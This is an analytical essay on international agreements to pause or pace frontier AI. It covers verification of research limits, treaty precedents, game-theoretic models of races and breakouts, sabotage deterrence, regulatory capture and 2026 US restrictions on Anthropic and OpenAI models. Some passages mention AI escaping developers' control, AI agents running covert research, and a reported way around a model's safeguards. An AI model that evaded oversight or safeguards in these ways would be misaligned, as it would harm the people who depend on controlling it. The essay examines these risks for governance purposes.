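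Research is much harder to observe than hardware. According to a study cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster this small, and the draft treaty would not require owners to declare them.

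The task is easier because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. It also helps that, at a reasonable guess, only a few tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Most would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If algorithms improved in proportion to effort, a fall to 10 percent would stretch the eight months in the formula to 80. A project with 1.5 percent of the leader's compute would then need 40 years to catch up instead of four.

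That calculation shows how much a long halt depends on limiting research, but it assumes that people still do the research. A law that deters human researchers has no effect on an AI agent, and one capable model can run as thousands of copies. Once AI can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of the model. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if such AI exists before the agreement does.

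The paper lists 28 possible measures. For finding secret projects, Scher has the most confidence in informants and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could offer informants money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants on a secret AI project may be harder to find, because the project would be small and a government could choose loyal staff.

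At known companies, AI could screen code and experiments for forbidden work and refer only suspicious cases to human inspectors. Inspectors could also review every training run on monitored chips for undeclared methods. A secret team might still discover a better algorithm, but using it in the world's largest data centres would reveal the discovery. Reviewing training runs seems the most useful of the measures because it does not require finding the team. However, it could miss an algorithm good enough not to need a large data centre.

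Plan A would make research public. Outsiders could then judge whether a company's safety claims were sound, and neither government would have to guess what the other had discovered. But every secret project would get the same ideas. A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* argued that open publication has driven most of the field's progress, and that a serious plan would punish people for spreading new methods. The AI Futures Project answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, though it was open to stricter rules if there was enough support and a way to limit the harm.

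Another participant pointed out that secrecy might not help for long. If American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any highly efficient algorithm, and either could then use it in secret. Restricting publication would still keep the algorithm from criminals and smaller states, but it would do much less to protect the United States and China from each other.

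### Approving the next step

A treaty that only sets prohibitions is simpler than one that also allows development to resume. Carlsmith thinks governments will need the second kind, because few will agree to stop without knowing how the halt could end. But evaluators may need to see how developers built a new model to decide whether it is safe.

Within one country, a company can show its secrets to a regulator whose officials do not compete with it and must not pass them on. It is hard to find anyone neutral between rival countries. If an international body included Chinese staff, American officials would assume that anything they showed it would reach Beijing, and Chinese officials would fear that American staff would pass secrets to Washington. Any leaked method could also help secret projects and so shorten how long the agreement could hold.

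Carlsmith considers several possible solutions to this problem. Countries could share their methods freely, but the leading country would lose its advantage in algorithms, perhaps just before the agreement collapsed. They could give up on approving new models, at least for a while. An AI might eventually examine a safety case and report only its conclusion, if both sides trusted the AI. He thinks the problem could seriously obstruct an agreement between rivals.

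Plan A solves much of the problem of evaluators leaking secrets by making research public, which leaves fewer secrets to leak. The United States would give up its lead in methods from the start, but it would still have more chips. Plan S postpones the problem for the largest models by banning them, but even a medium-sized run needs approval from inspectors of both countries. Before they approve it, the developer must submit all its code and give the technical body supervised access to its data. The problem would return in full when governments had to decide whether to lift the ban.

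A safety case based on strong containment might reveal less than others, because the developer could show inspectors the locks, cameras and network limits without explaining how it trained the model. Such a case would suit Plan A's pause, when safety depends mainly on keeping the AIs contained. It would not be enough to approve a superintelligence, which nobody expects to contain that way.

### What earlier treaties can teach

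Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could inspect each other's former missile facilities for 13 years. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency now monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Declared sites, regular visits and permanent cameras would also suit large data centres.

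Treaties have set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made its members scrap dozens of large warships, so there is precedent for Plan S's ban on models no bigger than some that existed in 2025. The 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty might similarly begin with large data centres and leave small experiments alone, although that exemption would matter more each year as algorithms improved.

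Nuclear arms control is a less useful model for an AI agreement in other ways. An inspector who counts missiles knows roughly what they can do, but better algorithms could triple what the same AI chips can do within a year. Counting chips is also not enough because they can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model within a day. Model weights and algorithms are also far easier to copy than uranium is to enrich.

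The Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, but it did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from building weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that with superintelligence, a single such failure could be fatal. If so, an equally successful treaty would not be good enough for a permanent ban, but it could gain several years, which is all that Plan A requires.

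The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more hopeful precedent in some ways. It dealt with commercial products made by private companies, as an AI treaty would. Its members tightened the limits in stages as the science improved, and they restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined. The United States put its obligations into domestic law by amending the Clean Air Act, and it could regulate AI companies in the same way.

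But industry could replace the chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol at a tolerable price. No known substitute for more capable AI offers the same profits and military advantages, although today's models and specialised systems could supply some of the benefits. Cheating on the protocol also leaves traces in the air, whereas a secret discovery about algorithms would not. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

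Earlier negotiators also had more time. START I took nine years of intermittent talks. To reach the agreement that Plan A imagines for 2029, the United States and China have about three years to settle the rules, train inspectors and test their methods in working data centres.

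## Whether rivals would keep an agreement

Inspectors who check whether a rival has stopped will usually also learn how far it has got. In some models of technology races, this knowledge leads both sides to take more risks.

### When more knowledge makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

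A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 3 and enmity is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by a small amount would raise a team's chance of winning by only a third of that amount, but it would raise the chance of disaster by half that amount, because the cut creates danger only if the team wins, which happens half the time.

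If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x below 2 chooses a safety level of x/2, so disaster is possible only when both teams are below 2. The chance of disaster is 4/27, or about 15 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A team that leads by 0.3 takes a 70 percent risk of disaster, because with more precautions it would lose to a rival that took none. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 8/27, or about 30 percent.

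The paper's formulas give these results for other races with the same µ:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0 percent | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 40 percent | 50 percent | 54 percent |

In this example, halving the enmity between two teams almost cancels the harm from full knowledge. Adding three teams does far more harm than any amount of information. This matters for open release, which brings more developers near the frontier.

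Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave room for luck. In their model of two countries, country i wins with probability

exp(m · kᵢ) / [exp(m · kᵢ) + exp(m · kⱼ)]

Here k is a country's capability minus its safety, and m is the race's decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead improves the odds. For two equally capable countries that know they are equal and have an enmity of 1, the best safety level works out at 2/m, up to a maximum of 1:

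| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety each country chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 percent | 1 | 0 percent |
| 4 | 60 percent | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| 10 | 73 percent | 0.2 | 80 percent |
| 20 | 88 percent | 0.1 | 90 percent |

Revealing capabilities can therefore help or harm, because countries compete less when they discover a wide gap but cut precautions to get ahead when they discover they are level. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulated example, revealing capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures and researchers become surer of what will work. If AI follows that pattern, countries should exchange information about capabilities early, because doing so near the end could be harmful.

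Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster, which probably describes AI better. Each country then has less reason to be careful, because it bears the full burden of its own caution but protects itself from only part of the danger. If both countries' precautions matter equally, this can halve the level of safety they choose.

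The researchers illustrate the model with two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information would have calmed that race. The public launch of Sputnik sped up the space race, because it showed the United States that it was close behind, and the Americans launched their own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

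It's unclear whether the United States and China would look close or far apart in AI, because their best public models are a few months apart but the United States has several times as much compute. A follower may also have its own reasons to hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

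All these models describe races without an agreement. Countries that have agreed to stop mainly need to know whether their rivals are complying. Inspectors could report this without revealing how close any country is to a breakthrough. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### What inspections give away

Inspectors find it hard to check compliance without also learning other sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to be transparent enough for each side to detect cheating, but secure enough that inspections do not give the other side a military advantage. If detecting cheating requires more access than a country can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both countries would be better off with one.

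Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was. If monitoring were perfect, a country could gain no more by cheating on a deal than it could without one, and the deal would save both sides the cost of arming. So distrust alone does not explain why arms control is rare.

Inspections can fail even when there is little to find, as they did in Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction gave other countries reason to doubt that Iraq had disarmed, and their doubt contributed to the 2003 invasion.

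Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without them. The great powers did limit large warships, because spies could count them without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

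For AI, the problem depends on what else an inspector would see. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that controlling military AI in general would fail, because armies and businesses use similar systems. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. A country could also reduce the risk of inspectors learning its secrets by keeping these data centres separate from the ones that run its military AI.

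That optimism now looks somewhat dated. The companies closest to superintelligence use the same chips to train models and to serve millions of customers, and if the limit on training runs were low, a forbidden run could take up a small part of one site's capacity. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make the inspectors' task harder. Inspectors would then need to look closely at ordinary commercial work, where they would see much more that a country wants to protect.

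Inspections would also burden some states more than others. Coe and Vaynman argue that they threaten a closed state more than one with a free press and privately owned facilities, because outsiders already know more about the open state. By that reasoning, China has more to lose than the United States from identical inspection rules, and might ask for something in return. But governments sometimes accept the risk. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals who had expected deceit uncertain enough about each other to attempt an agreement with intensive inspections.

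### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

How much inspection an agreement needs depends on how much a country would gain by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and advances only if it fears the other will.

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the belief that makes people want to race, that the first country with superintelligence could overpower all others. If this is true, an AI that escaped its developers' control could overpower them too. Other nuclear powers would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, and whoever controlled the AI would gain enough power at home to endanger democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that nobody should want to win such a race. Gan, in the paper on agreements,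 assumes a prisoner's dilemma instead. The units in the two examples differ, so only the order within each column matters:

| Outcome for one country | Katzke and Futerman | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 2.5 |
| It advances while the other holds back | 2 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1.0 |
| It holds back while the other advances | 0 | 0.6 |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other will do so with probability q, where

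10q > 2q + 1 · (1 − q), or q > 1/9

So an 11 percent chance that the rival is complying would be enough to make compliance worthwhile, and even poor inspections could support an agreement. That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 assigned to a country that advances alone. If that payoff were 9, the required chance would rise to 50 percent, and above 10 the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

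Fear can also start a race in a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. A government that considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control would build its own.

Whether rivals would keep an agreement depends on which game their governments believe they are playing, even if a well-informed observer would disagree. Trump's "hoax" remark suggests that he sees far less danger in winning than Katzke and Futerman do. Officials who dismiss loss of control may still fear that a rival would attack, and that fear alone could make advancing less attractive. Designing an agreement for a prisoner's dilemma is safer, because inspections strong enough to deter a government tempted to cheat should also reassure one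 that fears its rival will cheat.

### The price of deterring a breakout

Gan works out how much inspection would be enough in that harder case. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out, meaning that it resumes research during the pause, and succeeds before the other responds. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs are then:

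- Both pause: 0.9 · (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- A breakout succeeds: 0.8 · (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: 0.6 · (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- A country waits while its rival advances: 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without inspections, both countries advance and each gets 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. If the chance of catastrophe from a lone breakout were above 34 percent instead of 20, the game would be a trust dilemma, because a successful breakout would be worth less than 2.5 and neither country would want to attempt one while the other complied.

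Inspectors discover a secret breakout at an average rate of m findings a month. The country that complied has a response window of w months, the time it has to detect the breakout and answer it before losing its position. The chance of a finding within that window is 1 − exp(−mw). After a timely finding the complying country restarts its own research, and both get the racing payoff. A breakout therefore doesn't pay if

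exp(−mw) · 3.2 + [1 − exp(−mw)] · 1.0 ≤ 2.5

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause, Gan sets the window at 12 months, the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader in the main example. The countries then need at least 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout and would have only a 32 percent chance of doing so in time.

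That is enough because a country whose breakout fails loses much more than it would gain by succeeding. A government that cares more about safety than about the average outcome would probably want better protection, since a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take 0.192 findings a month.

Inspections also have drawbacks for both countries, and neither will accept them if they outweigh the agreement's benefits. Gan assumes that m findings a month reduce the agreement's value to each country by 27 × m. Before inspections are counted, the agreement is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 to each, so they will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. That rate is enough to make a breakout unprofitable at the start, but it is less than a third of what the more cautious government would want.

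### Why the time to respond shrinks

If both countries keep adding chips during the pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but either could close it faster by breaking the agreement. The response window shrinks, so inspectors must find a breakout sooner:

| Months into the pause | Follower's time to catch up, in months | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
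| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 1.80 |

Once the cost passes 1.5, both countries would rather race than accept it. This happens when the window falls below 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). The follower's catch-up time falls below that level at month 18.9.

Halving the cost of inspections would help a great deal, because the countries could afford twice as many findings and manage with a window of 3.45 months. Cooperation would then last until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. After that, too little of the pause would remain for a secret project to catch up before both countries restarted. If inspections cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible even at the start.

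The countries could also promise to do equally good safety research and let inspectors verify it. In Gan's takeoff model, this reduces the risk from a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. The same cut would lower the chance of catastrophe in the game from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. Pausing is then worth about 2.6 to each country, so a breakout is less tempting and inspections are worth more. The window they need falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The gain disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of inspections by more than 27 percent.

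None of these dates is close to the end of Plan A's five-year pause. But Plan A would also control the supply of new chips, and Gan's result depends on compute doubling every six months. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would hold only until month 10.9. If an agreement stopped compute from growing, the response window in Gan's model would not shrink, although better algorithms could still shorten it in practice. A treaty that pauses research but lets both countries build data centres freely is therefore poorly designed.

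### What the dates depend on

Gan presents these dates as illustrations and says there is no evidence on which to base the values for survival and control. The most useful results are about which changes help and by how much.

How long an agreement lasts depends heavily on the follower's catch-up time. If the follower relies less on diffusion and needs 7.6 months instead of 12, cooperation ends at month 2.5. If it needs about seven months, as Parrack's figures imply, an agreement would last almost no time at the original inspection cost. At half that cost, an agreement with the 7.6-month follower would last well into its second year. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start unless inspections became cheaper.

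Gan also assumes that breaking out doesn't get easier for the leader over time. The follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout, even though the leader would be adding chips too. If this window shrinks in the same way and 12 months of full-speed progress is enough for a decisive lead, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

In the game, even a temporary lead is decisive. But in Gan's takeoff model, a leader overtaken during a 36-month pause still finishes takeoff first. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if the follower can use its lead before the original leader finishes, for example in a cyberattack. If only the final result counts, the follower has much less reason to cheat than the game suggests.

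An unequal agreement is also harder to keep. If the leader expects 55 percent of control in a race, and the follower 45 percent, the follower gains less by cooperating and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. The leader could compensate the follower. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. In AI, the leader could share medical or industrial systems, as long as they did not also help the follower build stronger models.

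Either too much or too little danger can weaken an agreement. In Gan's takeoff model, a race between the two countries carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If both governments believed this, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, and the follower would know it. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation lasts from then until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is believable at once, but avoiding a race is worth much less. Cooperation then ends almost immediately at the original inspection cost, and lasts only until month 5.3 at half that cost.

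A believable threat also requires a government that acts promptly. If restarting research takes one month, cooperation ends at month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and if it takes two months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. A one-year delay would use up even the longest response window in Gan's main example. Negotiators could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what each country may do after a violation is found.

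Gan assumes that inspectors' findings are public and always true, and that inspections cost money but reveal no secrets. Real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that secrets would often matter more than money. Gan also leaves out some factors that might make cooperation easier. For example, countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by cheating. But even the best inspections in Gan's model don't guarantee cooperation, because if each country expects the other to race, both will. The countries also need some reason to believe that the agreement will work.

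### Deterrence by sabotage

Some researchers would rely on threats instead of consent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate others with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Rivals could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If governments believed the threat, none would try to build superintelligence alone, and all would slow down without having to trust each other.

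The idea borrows from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would let a rival gain an unbeatable advantage. They conclude that governments should try to make those threats stable. Katzke and Futerman make a similar prediction but treat it as a reason to avoid the race. They fear that a government might risk a limited attack, perhaps even with small nuclear weapons, hoping it would not lead to full-scale war.

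The threat can work only if governments know when to carry it out. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that there must be a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but no comparable event marks the last safe moment in AI research. OpenAI needed days to connect its own models to the attack on Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence agency could easily misjudge a secret laboratory's progress. Its government might then attack too late to achieve anything, or start a war over a harmless project.

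Sabotage may also gain little time. If a country's compute doubles every six months and an attack destroys half its chips, the country is back at its previous level six months later, unless the attack also damages its supply of new chips. Its researchers would still know their methods and could keep copies of their models elsewhere. The attacker would have to strike repeatedly, and the country would expect further attacks after the first.

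In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see one advantage in mutual deterrence, since it slows both countries down while a race speeds them up. But they doubt it would last. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". Deterrence therefore conflicts with another safety measure, because the security companies need to prevent theft of their models would also protect them from the milder forms of sabotage.

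*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM never reaches a Nash equilibrium and makes miscalculation more likely. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The claim that no equilibrium exists seems too strong, because two countries that could reliably see and stop each other's projects would have good reason to hold back. The danger of miscalculation is the better objection, because neither country is likely to be able to do this reliably.

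Threats of sabotage could also make inspections harder to negotiate. An inspector who records where a country keeps its chips, how it cools them and who runs them also collects information an attacker needs. Chinese officials who expected an American strike would have the same reason to obstruct inspectors that Iraq had. Plan A tries to use this vulnerability to reassure both sides by placing some of each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. That might deter a breakout, but both governments would have to accept the exposure before they had much reason to trust each other.

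## How control could concentrate power or be misused

A regulator strong enough to make the largest AI companies obey a limit would also have great power over everyone else, and so would inspectors who could make a rival superpower obey one. Some critics of pacing agree that AI is dangerous but expect whoever controls its pace to abuse that power.

### Rules that favour the companies asking for them

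Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had used the term for Amodei's November proposals. In September, Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes a demand that companies stop pretending they need an antitrust exemption to "form a cartel".

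Rules can favour large companies without anyone intending it. An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. Even a cap that limits every company to the same percentage of its compute for capability research can protect the leader. Suppose a challenger has a third of the leader's compute and puts 90 percent of it into capability research, while the leader puts in 50 percent. The challenger then has 60 percent as much research compute as the leader. If a cap limits both to 15 percent, the challenger has only 33 percent as much.

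Legislators can exempt small developers, as California's SB 27 would. This protects start-ups, but not a well-funded challenger close to the frontier. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which such a challenger might take to mean that the leading companies would keep their lead. The antitrust complaint is easier to answer, because if a government sets the limit, the companies do not have to agree on one among themselves.

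Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. The European Union's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works poorly for rare disasters. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so a lawsuit would have cost OpenAI little, even though the incident revealed a much larger danger. If a catastrophe did occur, a company could not pay for damage that exceeded its own worth.

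People who want strict regulation also complain of regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Karpf compares evaluators who depend on AI companies to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, and argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company staff they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation but does not want it left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

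In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

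Safety advocates thought this far too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes three main problems:

- Evaluators would certify themselves and need no licence, so they could compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would have to consider how blocking it might harm the developer, users and the public, but the bill does not mention the harm of leaving it available.
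- The department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, yet the bill would override state laws on frontier AI.

Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill's wording on state laws. Its head of federal affairs said the draft left out some of what the company wants, partly because the company was still working out how to turn newer ideas about pacing into law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for.

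The draft's rules are weak, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic wants heavy rules to crush smaller rivals. But a leading company can also gain from weak rules, especially if they replace stricter ones. The accusation of regulatory capture therefore fits this draft better than it fits Amodei's November principles, which include a waiting period and would let states pass stricter rules in most areas. Hashim thinks the draft is weak because Anthropic feared a "capricious executive branch", and the company had a reason to.

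### What officials did in June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote that governments should usually not use their "grave powers" too hastily. But he also thought AI policy was moving too slowly, and he called for mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, as Axios reported on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

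Two days later, the Commerce Department used existing export law against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its letter barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company had to switch the models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter did not detail the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

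The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to the online law journal Just Security. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence, and has often done so for chips bound for China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expresses more doubt that export law covers access to a model that stays on the company's computers. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of export controls told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

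After two weeks, the department let named organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that by 1 July the department had lifted the controls on both models without explaining them.

According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), US officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with the government approving access customer by customer. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now deciding which companies could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*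 (2026).

The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so it is reasonable to suspect that officials restricted the company in retaliation. But they also restricted OpenAI, which suggests that security was at least part of the reason. They explained so little that outsiders could not tell whether retaliation also played a part. A government could use the same kind of letter to stop a dangerous model or to punish a critic, and officials who approve customers one by one could reward their friends.

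These restrictions also did little to control the pace of AI development. Anthropic's American employees could still use the suspended models for research, while customers lost all access.

In June the administration also reportedly told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Publishing some test results could help attackers, but if only officials see the results, nobody else can check their claim that a model is too dangerous to sell or safe enough to use.

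Officials who ration compute could abuse that power, for instance by finding reasons to deny chips to a company they dislike. A cap set as a published percentage for every large developer gives them much less room to do this than case-by-case approval. In this respect, the cap in SB 27 is safer than the bill's other provision, which would let a state agency limit the rate of progress in ways the bill does not specify.

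### A single project and permanent inspectors

Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power, but this worries him less about most domestic rules. A regulator can approve or stop a product without controlling it. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building any, and companies still compete to make them.

Rival countries have no neutral regulator to turn to. They might merge their AI projects so that they have no secrets from each other, or one country might gain enough military power to impose limits on everyone else's AI development. In both cases, the people who decide how fast AI advances would also control the most capable AI.

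People who control superintelligence might need far fewer others to carry out their orders. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president partly because their values and interests differ from the president's. AI that did their jobs could remove that restraint. *Liberty by Design* similarly argues that institutions in general fail if the people in them leave.

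Inspectors' powers would probably grow, because they would have to look for ever smaller clusters of chips as algorithms improved. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research much scarier than chip inspections. An agency that could read researchers' messages might use what it learned against political opponents, and it could always argue that the danger had not passed in order to keep its powers.

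Governments can avoid much of this risk by limiting inspections to large data centres and accepting that the agreement will last only a few years. An agreement also does not have to merge projects, since separate companies would keep competing under Plan A. Plan S, however, would eventually restart development in a single monitored project, so it only postpones the problem.

### If democracies hold back

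Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have often been too reluctant to admit that some forms of restraint could help such states, perhaps permanently.

How much this matters depends on whether the rival also slows down. In an example of Carlsmith's, a country that rushes to superintelligence alone faces a 50 percent chance of extinction. If its rival gets there first, the chance is 60 percent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 percent. Carlsmith does not put values on the outcomes that humanity survives. Suppose that a world led by one's own country is worth 1, a world led by the rival is worth v, extinction is worth 0, and mutual restraint leads to a world halfway between the first two. The expected values are then:

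- Rushing alone: 0.5 · 1 = 0.5
- Both holding back: 0.9 · (1 + v)/2
- Holding back while the rival rushes: 0.4 · v

Mutual restraint is better than rushing alone whenever v is above 0.11, so even someone who thinks a world led by the rival would be only an eighth as good as one led by their own country should prefer mutual restraint. If mutual restraint only reduced the risk to 30 percent, v would have to be above 0.43. But holding back while the rival rushes is worse than rushing for any v up to 1.

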